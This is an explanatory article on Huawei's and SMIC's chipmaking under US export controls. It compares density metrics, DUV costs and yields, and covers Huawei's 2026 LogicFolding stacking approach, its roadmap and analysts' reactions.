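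The lack of EUV explains only part of this. The M1 core also does 35% more work in each clock cycle, which depends largely on the core's design. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the older process and Huawei's designs. The two are hard to separate because a denser process gives designers more transistors to use in improving the core.

### Why one process has two densities

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, puts the density of N+3 at 113 MTr/mm² and that of TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm process, at about 224, or about twice as many transistors in the same area. Huawei gives 155 MTr/mm² for its 2025 processor, which it identifies as the Kirin 9030 Pro in the July 2026 version of its paper, according to TrendForce. The 113 and 155 figures describe the same silicon, but Epoch AI and Huawei calculate density differently.

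The formula is in He Tingbo (2026), *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, a paper by Huawei's semiconductor chief:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

A strip of logic one gate pitch wide and one row high has room for two transistors. On N+3 this strip measures 57 by 228 nm, or 12,996 nm². That gives a density of 154 million transistors per square millimetre, which matches Huawei's figure apart from rounding.

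No real circuit is this dense, because designers have to leave gaps between its parts. A two-input NAND gate, a common building block, has four transistors. They fit into a width of two gate pitches, but the NAND gate typically needs a third to isolate it from its neighbour. Its density on N+3 is therefore 4 / (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm), or about 103 MTr/mm².

The 113.4 figure is a weighted average called the Bohr metric, which gives 60% of the weight to the NAND gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit. He Tingbo notes next to the formula that Kirin designs use 68% of the available area. Multiplying 155 by 0.68 to correct for this gives about 105, so her paper and the teardown are roughly consistent.

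The higher figure becomes misleading when someone compares it with another company's density on the usual measure. Ahmad and Wagner treat 138 MTr/mm² as equal to TSMC's 5 nm process. Next to that, 155 would make N+3 look denser than a 5 nm process, which contradicts TechInsights' measurements. Applying both methods to each process gives a consistent picture:

| Process | Bohr metric (MTr/mm²) | Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) |
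|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | 146 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | 154 |
| A process as dense as TSMC's 5 nm | 138 | about 187 |

SMIC's lead over N6 is about 5% by either method, and its process remains about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm.

### What it costs to do without EUV

A layer of a 5 nm chip needs one EUV exposure, or two at most, but at least four with DUV, according to a Korean press report copied on the industry site SemiWiki. At a 2023 conference, Chinese groups discussed using six masks for a single layer, according to another SemiWiki article.

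TSMC's 5 nm process has up to 14 EUV layers, according to an article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If each layer took four DUV exposures instead, the factory would need 56 exposures where TSMC needs 14. If we assume that each of the 42 extra passes takes one day, a wafer would spend six weeks longer in the factory. N+3 needs fewer passes because it is not as fine as a 5 nm process. Engineers also learn more slowly, because they have to wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield.

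SMIC does not publish its yields for these processes, so the public figures are outside estimates. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was charging 40% to 50% more for 5 nm and 7 nm products than TSMC did for similar ones, and that its yield at 7 nm was less than a third of TSMC's. The prices came from three people connected to Chinese chip designers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Engineers quoted by Asia Times were more optimistic about yield and thought SMIC might reach 50% at 7 nm and 30% to 40% at 5 nm. But they said a 5 nm chip could cost several times as much with DUV as with EUV.

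Later estimates are similar. Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities quoted in the Korean report, expected SMIC's 5 nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's, which was over 90%, and its price to be 50% higher. In March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* cited a report that put the yield at a third of TSMC's and the extra cost of a wafer at up to 50%. The same month, Lee and Li's *SiCarrier bets on DUV for 5nm chips as SMIC's yield stalls* also put the yield at a third of TSMC's.

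These reports may agree partly because some of them go back to the same few people. The same fraction appears for 7 nm in 2024 and for 5 nm in 2025, although yields normally differ between processes and improve with time. Still, all the reports suggest yield problems, and so do the teardowns. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly spaced wires, according to 3DTested.

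A higher wafer cost and a lower yield both raise the cost of each working chip, and their effects multiply. If a SMIC wafer costs 50% more than a TSMC wafer and yields a third as many working chips, each working chip costs 4.5 times as much. If the yields are instead 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC, each working chip costs 2.7 times as much.

Analysts estimated that a TSMC 5 nm wafer cost $17,000 when the process was new, according to the article on CSET's website. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 450 chips the size of the Kirin 9030, which measures 140 mm². At a 90% yield, each working chip would cost about $42. If the wafer cost 50% more and the yield were 30%, each would cost about $190. Huawei can probably absorb a difference of $150 in an expensive phone. It may not pay the full difference, because SMIC can sell below cost. The Chinese government has given the industry more than $100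 billion in support, according to CSIS.

Defects reduce yield much more for large AI chips. Epoch AI assumed a 70% yield for a phone processor of 137 mm² and calculated that the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since TSMC made many of the larger dies and Huawei expected to rely much more on SMIC for the smaller ones.

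### How much was still foreign

The Ascend 910C is poor evidence of what China could make by itself, because a teardown found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

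By then, SMIC had been making 7 nm phone chips for Huawei for a year, and 7 nm does not require EUV. So Huawei probably turned to TSMC because SMIC could not make enough large dies at an acceptable yield. For large AI chips, SMIC's low output mattered as much as its inability to print finer lines.

Huawei also benefited from a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, and expected the stock to run out in 2026.

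Huawei's phones contained foreign memory too. The Mate 60 Pro had memory chips from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei and was investigating how the phone came to contain them. In the Mate 80 Pro of 2025, Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory of a type in volume production since 2022. They concluded that it was current memory, not old stock. The more expensive Pro Max had memory from both Samsung and CXMT, a Chinese company. By the end of 2025, then, China could supply some of the phones' memory, but Huawei still used foreign chips as well.

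The factories depended on foreign machines even more. In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment needed for a 7 nm factory. According to 3DTested, SMIC developed N+3 with machines it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones. It exposed the wafers on immersion machines from ASML. According to American Affairs, SMIC was under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs, and it pushed these machines so far beyond their intended use that yields were often low and inconsistent.

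Analysts disagree about the software Huawei used to design its chips. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the Kirin 9000s with pirated American programs, because it had announced its own tools for 14 nm chips only in March 2023, too late for a 7 nm phone chip that went on sale that August. Ahmad and Wagner see the Kirin 9000s and its successors as evidence that Huawei already had working Chinese design tools. CSIS's argument from timing is persuasive for the Kirin 9000s but hardly applies to the Kirin 9030, which came two years later.

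### Spring 2026

SMIC could still make its process denser. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 with a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, which would give 138 MTr/mm² and match TSMC's 5 nm process. But at least one more layer of wiring would have to go below the 38 nm limit of double patterning, so it would need quadruple patterning. They expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. A later N+5, with power and contacts on the back of the chip, might reach 164 MTr/mm², still well below the density TSMC already offered with N3P.

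SMIC was also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, because the government had told it to. This could increase the number of chips China makes, though it does not improve the processes themselves, and it weakens controls aimed at SMIC alone.

A Bloomberg report published by Fortune on 25 May 2026 put the Huawei-SMIC partnership about five years behind TSMC. It did not explain how the gap was measured, but comparing transistor density gives a similar gap. TSMC was starting volume production at 5 nm in mid-2020, and SMIC's best process in late 2025 was still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

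He Tingbo said at the conference where she announced LogicFolding that Huawei's conventional scaling had plateaued six years earlier, after the US controls. She was presenting a new method, which gave her a reason to describe the old one as exhausted. "Plateaued" is also slightly too strong for SMIC, whose step from N+2 to N+3 raised density by about 22% in two years. But it fits Huawei's own products. The top speed of its phone processors rose only from 2.6 GHz in 2023 to 2.75 GHz in 2025, according to her paper. The 2025 processor was also built on a less dense process than the one TSMC used to make Huawei's 2020 processor.

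## May 2026: what Huawei announced and how LogicFolding works

He Tingbo gave her keynote on 25 May 2026 at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS) in Shanghai. She argued that shrinking transistors had always been a way to make signals arrive sooner, and that chipmakers could do this by other means. She calls this τ (tau) scaling, after the symbol engineers use for delay. Huawei (2026) said in a statement the same day that by 2031 its high-end chips would reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process. He Tingbo told reporters that Huawei could make significant progress without EUV machines, according to Fortune.

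Huawei planned to use LogicFolding first in a phone processor due that autumn. The chip, which Huawei calls Kirin 2026 in its papers, went on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

Huawei also said it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips in six years based on τ scaling, an idea broad enough to include techniques such as strained silicon, which Huawei had used in earlier products. None of the 381 chips used LogicFolding. They show that Huawei kept designing chips under the controls, but they are not evidence that stacking works.

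On the day of the speech, He Tingbo posted a paper on ChinaXiv, a preprint site of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ChinaXiv's *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026) lists a second version dated 3 July, with more measurements and a longer roadmap, and a separate paper on heat, dated 4 September.

He Tingbo's July version of the paper corrected parts of her May version, according to *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026). In May she wrote that the power efficiency of the main processor core improved by 41%, which would mean using 29% less power for the same work. In July she wrote that the core used 41% less power at equal performance, which is an efficiency gain of 69%. She also weakened her claim that production experience showed delay in mobile devices falling by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and now presents that rate as an expectation for the next ten years.

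### Why shorter wires make a faster chip

A signal travels along a wire as a change in voltage. To change the voltage at the far end, current has to flow through the wire's resistance (R) and charge its capacitance (C), which is the amount of charge it stores per volt. The time constant for this is:

τ = R × C

A wire's resistance and capacitance both increase in proportion to its length, so a wire twice as long has four times the delay. Engineers limit this delay by adding buffers, small amplifiers that divide a long wire into short segments. Buffers take up space, use power and add some delay of their own.

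Wires account for a larger share of delay as chips shrink, because thinner wires have more resistance. In a one-megabit block of on-chip memory, wiring and communication cause more than 70% of the total delay, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), a report on the keynote.

These delays limit a processor's clock speed. At each tick of the clock, storage circuits called flip-flops release their bits into a network of logic gates, and the results have to reach the next flip-flops before the next tick. The slowest route, called the critical path, determines how fast the clock can run. At the 2.75 GHz of the Kirin 9030 Pro, ticks are 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart. At the 3.1 GHz planned for Kirin 2026, they are 323 picoseconds apart, so Huawei had to remove up to 41 picoseconds from every path that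 was too slow.

LogicFolding does this by placing the gates of a critical path on two layers. If engineers divide a square block of logic measuring 1 mm on each side evenly between two layers, each layer is a square about 0.71 mm on each side. A wire that crosses the block is then 29% shorter, and its delay falls by half if it has no buffers. A signal that changes layers travels only a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) vertically.

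Huawei's measurements roughly match this simple geometry. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (Zhou, 2026), which summarizes the September paper, reports that one module's clock wiring is 28% shorter and needs 19,000 buffers instead of 43,600. Wires in a typical core are 20% shorter on average, and some on critical paths are up to 70% shorter. Cuts that large are possible where two gates that were far apart can sit almost directly above each other.

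The vertical connections have resistance and capacitance too, and some of them take up room that transistors could have used. Folding a circuit is worthwhile only if it saves more time on the wires than it loses on these connections. He Tingbo writes that folding is already worthwhile for phone chips' critical paths and on-chip memory, but that whether it is worthwhile depends on the workload.

### Joining two wafers

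The layers start as two separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring. The factory joins them by hybrid bonding. It polishes their surfaces flat, with tiny copper pads exposed in the insulating material, then turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other, presses them together and heats them slowly until the copper pads join. The temperature is 300 to 350°C, according to the Economic Observer's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the July paper. The factory also grinds away most of the silicon behind the transistors to make the layers very thin.

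The bonding pitch, the distance between neighbouring pads, determines how finely engineers can divide a circuit. The pads on Kirin 2026 have a pitch of 1.5 μm (1,500 nm), while the top layer of wiring on each wafer has a pitch of about 720 nm. Huawei calls the ratio between the two, about 2.1 here, the gear ratio.

If the ratio is high, there are too few pads for the number of wires, so many wires have to run sideways to reach a free pad and back again on the other layer. This adds back the wire length that folding was supposed to remove. Designers can still place whole functional blocks on different layers, because blocks need relatively few connections between them. Huawei says the ratio should be below 3 to split a single block across layers, which means a bonding pitch of about 2 μm or less. At a ratio of 1, every top wire can connect straight to the one facing it, and a designer can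 treat the second wafer almost like another layer of wiring.

A pitch of 1.5 μm allows about 440,000 pads per square millimetre. He Tingbo (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, puts the chip's total at 50 million, of which 10% to 15% carry signals. The rest presumably deliver power or help hold the wafers together. Test chips for the 2027 Kirin have a pitch of 1 μm and more than 100 million connections, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), and Huawei plans to reach 720 nm within three years. A later target of 480 nm would let the pads connect to finer wiring below the top layer.

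Pads connect the two layers to each other, but power and signals from outside must also pass through the silicon of one of them. They do so by through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that each need a small zone without transistors around them. The May paper lists these requirements:

| Requirement | Huawei's figure |
|---|---|
| Bonding pitch | below 2 μm |
| Alignment of the two wafers | within 0.5 μm |
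| Width of a TSV, and of the zone around it | below 1.5 μm |
| TSV pitch | below 6 μm |
| TSVs that fail | fewer than 100 per million |
| Failed TSVs that can be repaired | 99.9% |

Repair means switching to a spare connection. Suppose each chip has one million TSVs and an average of 100 fail per chip. Without spares, practically no chip would work. If 99.9% of failures can be repaired, the average falls to 0.1 unrepaired failures per chip, and about nine chips in ten have none.

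The method appeals to Huawei largely because bonding, though difficult, does not need the precision of advanced lithography. The alignment error of 0.5 μm is more than 300 times the 1.5 nm overlay that the Dutch government uses to define the immersion machines it controls.

The tools are also easier for China to buy. The Austrian company EV Group makes the machines for bonding whole wafers, and Epoch AI lists them as free of export controls. Export controls do cover machines that fill TSVs with copper, and those controls will matter more once Huawei adds more layers.

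There were two other ways to build such a chip. One is to cut up one wafer, test the dies and bond only the good ones to the other wafer. He Tingbo rejects this for LogicFolding because its accuracy is still at the micrometre level. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives export controls on the equipment as another reason, though Epoch AI lists that equipment as uncontrolled too. The other way is to build a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first. This allows even finer connections, but the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the lower ones.

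### Huawei's figures for the first chip

Huawei compares Kirin 2026 with the Kirin 9030 Pro, which has a single layer. It says both use the same process.

| Measure | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, by Huawei's formula | 155 MTr/mm² | 238 MTr/mm² | +53.5% |
| Top clock speed | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz | +12.7% |
| Core voltage at equal performance | 1.1 V | 0.9 V | −18% |
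| Core power at equal performance | 100 | 59 | −41% |
| Area at equal performance | 100 | 62.5 | −37.5% |
| Power per unit of area at equal performance | 100 | 94.4 | −5.6% |

Huawei gives the density gain as 55%, but an increase from 155 to 238 is a gain of 53.5%. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* uses the lower figure. Huawei says a gain of this size used to take three years of shrinking transistors.

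Huawei measured the higher clock speed at 1.1 V and the lower power at 0.9 V, so a user cannot have both in full at once. Shorter paths leave spare time in each clock cycle. Designers can use that time to run the chip faster or to lower the voltage, which saves power but slows the transistors.

Most of the power saving comes from the voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly:

P = C × V² × f

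Here C is the capacitance the chip charges each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Cutting the voltage from 1.1 V to 0.9 V reduces power by 33%. According to the September paper, the core matches its predecessor's performance at a 9% lower clock speed, which brings the reduction to 39%. If the two papers describe the same test, that leaves only about two percentage points of the 41% reduction for the direct effect of shorter wires.

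The lower clock speed also means that the new core does about 10% more work per clock cycle. Faster on-chip memory could explain this, since Huawei says folding raised the memory's operating frequency by over 40%, but so could a better core design. He Tingbo also attributes over 5% of the chip's performance to a technique for adjusting the clock's timing after manufacture, independently of the other changes. So Huawei's figures overstate what folding alone would do, because they compare two products that differ in several ways.

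The 41% saving comes from Huawei's internal test. According to Zhou, the core's saving is 23% on Geekbench 6, a widely used benchmark. Independent measurements were not possible until the phone went on sale that autumn.

### What "equivalent to 1.4 nm" means

The 238 MTr/mm² figure for Kirin 2026 is an equivalent density, which divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one. Two full layers at the older chip's density of 155 MTr/mm² would give 310. At 238, the second layer adds 83 to the older chip's density, a little over half of what a full layer would add. This fits the May paper, in which He Tingbo calls the first design deliberately conservative and says Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

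The July version extends the roadmap to 2031, as the Economic Observer reported:

| Year | Density (MTr/mm²) | Clock speed | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 2.75 GHz | On sale |
| 2026 | 238 | 3.1 GHz | Working silicon |
| 2027 | – | 3.39 GHz | Working silicon |
| 2028 | – | 3.71 GHz | In design |
| 2029 | – | 4.0 GHz | In design |
| 2030 | 292 | 4.3 GHz | Target |
| 2031 | over 400 | 5.0 GHz | Target |

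Density rises by only about 5% a year from 2026 to 2030, and then by at least 37% in a single year. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the first four years filling the second layer. That would bring density close to the limit of 310, so the final increase needs something beyond filling that layer.

With SMIC's present N+3 process, reaching 400 MTr/mm² would take 2.6 layers, so Huawei would need three. The possible N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner described would have about 187 MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula, so two full layers would reach only 374. The N+5 process they described would have roughly 220, so two layers would be enough if Huawei folded about 90% of the design. The 2031 target therefore depends on either a third layer or a process two steps beyond the one SMIC uses now. He Tingbo expects three, four and more layers over the next decade, but does not say how many the 2031 chip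 will have. Her May paper also gives two dates for 400 MTr/mm². In one passage, density reaches that figure by 2031, and in another it rises towards it between 2026 and 2035.

To compare Huawei's figure of 400 with TSMC's density, it has to be converted to the usual measure. For N+3, the usual measure gives about 73% of Huawei's value, and applying that ratio turns 400 into about 294. TechSoda, citing SemiAnalysis, gives 295 and considers that equal to TSMC's 1.4 nm process. The claim of equivalent density is therefore reasonable if one accepts dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer.

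According to Fortune, TSMC plans to start mass production at 1.4 nm in 2028. Epoch AI expects it by 2029. Huawei would thus reach the same density two or three years after TSMC, down from a gap of about five years in May 2026.

Besides increasing density, a 1.4 nm process reduces the energy each transistor needs to switch. Huawei's transistors would still be made on a 5 nm or 7 nm class process and would need more energy. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2031 chips to be worse than a single-layer 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

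### Twice the silicon and lower yields

The Economic Observer reported that each added layer requires another full round of lithography, deposition and polishing, and that two layers need nearly twice the equipment and materials. LogicFolding makes EUV less necessary for high density, but the extra processing means China needs more immersion DUV machines to make the same number of chips.

Bonding whole wafers also multiplies the yields. The factory cannot choose which dies to pair, so a good die often ends up on a defective one, and the stack fails. Suppose 70% of the dies on each wafer work, defects fall at random and the bonding itself never fails:

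| Layers | Stacks that work | Dies printed for each working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 49% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 34% | 8.7 |

In this example, a two-layer chip takes 2.9 times as much silicon as a single-layer chip of the same area. If it has the density of Kirin 2026, it contains only about 1.5 times as many transistors, so each transistor in a working chip takes nearly twice as much silicon.

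A single-layer chip with twice the area would also have a yield of 49%, because it would expose as much silicon to defects. Stacking is no worse for yield than making the chip bigger, as long as the bonding works, and it keeps the wires short. Testing the dies before bonding them would reduce the number printed for each working two-layer chip from 4.1 to 2.9. Huawei gives up that saving in return for the finer connections that whole-wafer bonding allows.

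The yield penalty is much larger for big chips. In Epoch AI's example, 12% of 800 mm² dies work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from them would work. This is a strong reason to start with phones. Huawei plans its first AI chip with LogicFolding for around 2030.

He Tingbo's answer to the yield problem is redundancy. She gives a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy". Because she lists this figure with the requirements for alignment and vertical connections, it most likely covers only the bonding process, not defects in the transistors and wiring of each layer. Spare circuits can help with those defects too, especially in memory. She describes the roadmap as economically viable, but the May paper gives no cost per chip or yield for finished chips.

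### Heat

After the keynote, critics mainly objected that a stacked chip would overheat. Two layers produce heat but share the surface area of one, and heat from the layer farther from the cooling side has to pass through the other. In her September paper, He Tingbo responds that most of a chip's energy goes into moving data, so shorter wires reduce the amount of heat it produces.

Li Jia, in *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*, reported her measurements for different parts of the chip, each at the same performance as in the Kirin 9030 Pro:

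| Part of the chip | Power | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| NPU (runs AI programs) | −66% | clock speed −63%, voltage from 0.85 V to 0.55 V |
| GPU (graphics) | −58% | voltage about 0.2 V lower |
| CPU performance core | −41% | clock speed −9% |
| DSP (signal processing) | −25% | area −40% |

The NPU has the best result, but Huawei also made it much larger, replacing one big core and two small ones with four big cores. By the formula above, the lower voltage and clock speed would have cut an unchanged NPU's power by about 85%. The actual saving was 66% because more circuits were running. Power per unit of area fell further, by 73%, which implies that the new NPU takes up about a quarter more area on the chip than the old one, even after folding.

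Chips can save power by running more circuits at a lower speed. This well-known approach also works on single-layer chips if they have room for the extra circuits, and LogicFolding helps by making that room. Running more circuits at a lower speed suits AI and graphics work, which divides easily into parallel tasks. It helps the CPU less, because many programs have to carry out their steps in order.

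The DSP results support the critics' concern about heat. Its power use fell by 25% but its area fell by 40%, so it produced 24% more heat per unit of area than before. He Tingbo reports that a redesigned version for the 2027 Kirin uses 47% less power than the single-layer original and produces less heat per unit of area.

The CPU core could have the same problem outside Huawei's chosen test. Its area is 37.5% smaller than its predecessor's, so even with the 23% power saving on Geekbench 6, it would use about 23% more power per unit of area. At its full 3.1 GHz and 1.1 V, the increase could be around 80% if the core charges about as much capacitance per clock cycle as before. He Tingbo warns that τ scaling shortens delays but does not necessarily save energy, and that designers who use all the time saved to raise the clock speed may end up with a hotter chip.

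Huawei also tries to avoid hot spots by not placing the most power-hungry blocks directly above one another. This may be enough in a phone. Epoch AI puts a phone chip's power at perhaps 10 W, which averages about 8 W/cm² over an area of about 1.2 cm². That is well below the limit for conventional cooling, which the Economic Observer gives as about 100 W/cm². However, individual hot spots are far above this average, and a phone can shed only a few watts for long periods.

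AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and more layers would make them harder to cool. The Economic Observer describes a Huawei design that has layers of synthetic diamond, which conducts heat very well, and tiny channels of liquid between them. According to the newspaper, the design can handle about 300 W/cm². Cailianshe's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026) noted that heat from the lower layer remains an unsolved problem even after the September paper.

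### Design software and further layers

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which places millions of small circuits and checks that every signal arrives in time. Current programs are mostly built for a single flat layer. Full LogicFolding requires software that handles the stack as one chip, assigns each small circuit to a layer and checks paths that cross between layers.

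Those checks are harder because transistors on different wafers vary more than transistors on the same wafer, so a signal may run fast on one layer and slow on the other. If the clock reaches the two layers at slightly different times, a flip-flop may store the wrong bit. Designers can leave larger safety margins, but this uses up some of the time that folding saved.

Huawei has preliminary EDA tools of its own, and He Tingbo calls better ones the most important investment of the next decade. Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted by the Economic Observer, considers EDA the biggest bottleneck. The newspaper puts Chinese tools about five to ten years behind foreign ones. Lin still thinks Huawei might reach its 2031 target a year or two early.

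Adding a third layer raises further manufacturing problems. Each round of bonding heats the existing layers, so Huawei wants to bond at lower temperatures. It also plans to end the TSVs lower in the wiring, at the sixth metal layer, which would free over 30% of the upper-level wiring space that the TSVs now obstruct. Wafers can bend, polishing can leave the surface uneven, and mechanical stress can build up between the layers. He Tingbo expects work on these problems and on the CPU to take another three to five years. The chips due before then have two layers, and Leiphone's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产* reported in October that tests of the 2027 Kirin had so far met expectations.

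### Earlier stacked chips

Other companies were stacking chips long before Huawei's announcement. Caixin Global (2026) cited two families of stacking technology, TSMC's 3D Fabric and Intel's Foveros. It wrote that Intel's stacked Lakefield processor failed because of heat and yield problems. AMD's V-Cache is extra cache memory bonded to some of its processors, and its MI350X AI chip has the circuits for input, output and internal communication on a separate lower layer. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its storage chips.

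These designs generally put different functions on different layers, so relatively few signals cross between them. Huawei says it aims to split a single block of logic across layers, which requires many more connections and much more precise timing. That would be a real advance, but the first chip may not go far towards it. Die photographs described by IT Home's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show one layer for logic and one for memory, which resembles AMD's V-Cache.

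Chipmakers with access to EUV are also turning to stacking, because shrinking transistors has become slower and more expensive. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) predicts that future gains in performance will come from using methods such as hybrid bonding to combine several dies. These companies can stack much denser layers than SMIC's. AMD's MI450X has a layer made on TSMC's 2 nm process on top of one made on TSMC's 3 nm process. According to TechSoda, SemiAnalysis calculated that the AMD chip has a density of 460 MTr/mm² when both layers are counted over the area of one, as Huawei does. That figure appears to use the usual measure of density, by which Huawei's target for 2031 is about 295 MTr/mm².

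## May to September 2026: how ASML, US officials and analysts responded

Investors were the most enthusiastic. On the day of He Tingbo's keynote, a Shanghai index that includes several large Chinese chip companies rose to a record, according to Fortune. SMIC's shares gained more than 18%, and Hua Hong's rose by the daily limit of 20%. Both companies make chips for others. Stacking would bring such manufacturers more work even if Huawei missed its density target, because a two-layer chip needs twice as many wafers.

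Most engineers and market analysts thought stacking was a sensible way for Huawei to improve its chips, but many doubted that it was new or that it would allow Huawei to catch up with TSMC.

### A new method or a new name

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American AI chip company Nvidia, told reporters in Taipei on 28 May that Huawei's approach was "a breakthrough for Huawei" but "no threat to TSMC", because TSMC had had the technology for ten years, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). TrendForce adds that Nvidia's own Blackwell and Rubin processors, as well as chips from AMD and Apple, rely heavily on TSMC's advanced packaging (methods of joining several chips into one unit). TSMC executives also called stacking standard industry practice, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

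"Ten years" is too long if it refers to the method closest to LogicFolding. Much of what TSMC has sold over that period places chips side by side on a shared base. Its process for bonding chips face to face with copper, SoIC, dates from 2018 and reached mass production in 2022, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). The same article also presents the opposite view, that US pressure forced Huawei to adopt its approach a decade before its competitors. Both views can be right, since Huawei began stacking chips after TSMC but relied on stacking earlier as its main way to raise density.

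Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who had seen the Mate 60 Pro's processor as a sign of how far China had come, was much less impressed by LogicFolding. In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, he wrote that there was little new in the keynote and that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He compared the history of chips to that of American land, where owners divided ranches into suburban plots, then into smaller plots, and finally put up apartment buildings. In his view, the industry has known how to build upwards for decades. Engineers have discussed stacking logic on logic for about fifty years, he wrote, but cost and heat kept it from catching on.

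Hutcheson's history explains why other companies didn't stack logic, but the cost argument is weaker for Huawei. Huawei can't buy a denser process from TSMC, so its alternative to stacking is another round of multiple patterning at SMIC, which is also expensive. Stacking may therefore make sense for Huawei even though it was too costly for fifty years. The objection about heat applies to Huawei as much as to anyone.

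His biggest uncertainty about the plan was how far Chinese companies had come with chip design software, and whether their tools could handle a folded design. He thought China's design software industry could become a major disruptive force. If so, outsiders would not be able to see the most important advance by taking a chip apart.

Other analysts thought the new part was the theory. Kitty Fok, managing director of the research firm IDC China, told Bloomberg that the tau scaling law summarized existing trends, but that Huawei appeared to be the first company to turn them into a coherent theory. Sinolytics, a China-focused consultancy, reached a similar conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *Semiconductors*, called the law a strategic rebranding rather than a technical breakthrough, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel also use packaging and system-level design to improve density and efficiency. Huawei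 differed by making this the main direction for progress and giving it a name.

Zhang also suggested why Huawei would want to do that. To build stacked chips, Huawei needs better design software, bonding equipment and materials from other Chinese companies, which have to decide where to invest. Publishing a named law with a roadmap to 2031 shows them what Huawei expects to buy. On this reading, the announcement could help coordinate the industry even if it contained no new engineering.

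On 29 May, a Chinese newspaper published a roundup of foreign reactions. He Hui, who leads semiconductor research on China at the market research firm Omdia, told Reuters that shortening connections was a practical way to improve performance when advanced processes are unavailable. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group told CNBC that Huawei had condensed an engineering strategy into a law. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, suggested this might be "another DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese AI company whose model surprised the industry in early 2025. The roundup was meant for Chinese readers and leaned towards praise, but He Hui and Triolo were describing Huawei's approach more than ranking it against TSMC's.

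Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, gave the most favourable technical assessment. In *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership*, he called the theory the "most theoretically coherent post-Moore framing yet", because it gives designers of processes, circuits and whole systems the same quantity to improve. He also found something new in the engineering, because if Huawei really bonds wafers at a pitch of 1.5 μm in production, its connections are finer than any that TSMC or Intel has shown in volume. Designers need very fine connections to split a single block of logic.

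Burke cautioned that Huawei applies its method selectively, within one chip that it controls completely, while TSMC and Intel have to offer theirs to dozens of customers with different needs. He added that fine bonding is easier to achieve on a test structure than across a full chip at a commercial yield. He expected TSMC and Intel to keep their lead in process nodes throughout the forecast period, and considered the design tools for LogicFolding immature. Futurum says it has worked for many technology companies, including those it discusses.

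Neither the critics nor the admirers dispute that others stacked chips first, and neither group expects stacking to make up for TSMC's better transistors. They disagree about whether finer bonding makes LogicFolding a different technology from SoIC. Huawei's figures were not enough to settle the question, and nobody outside the company could measure the chip before it went on sale in the autumn.

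### The density figures

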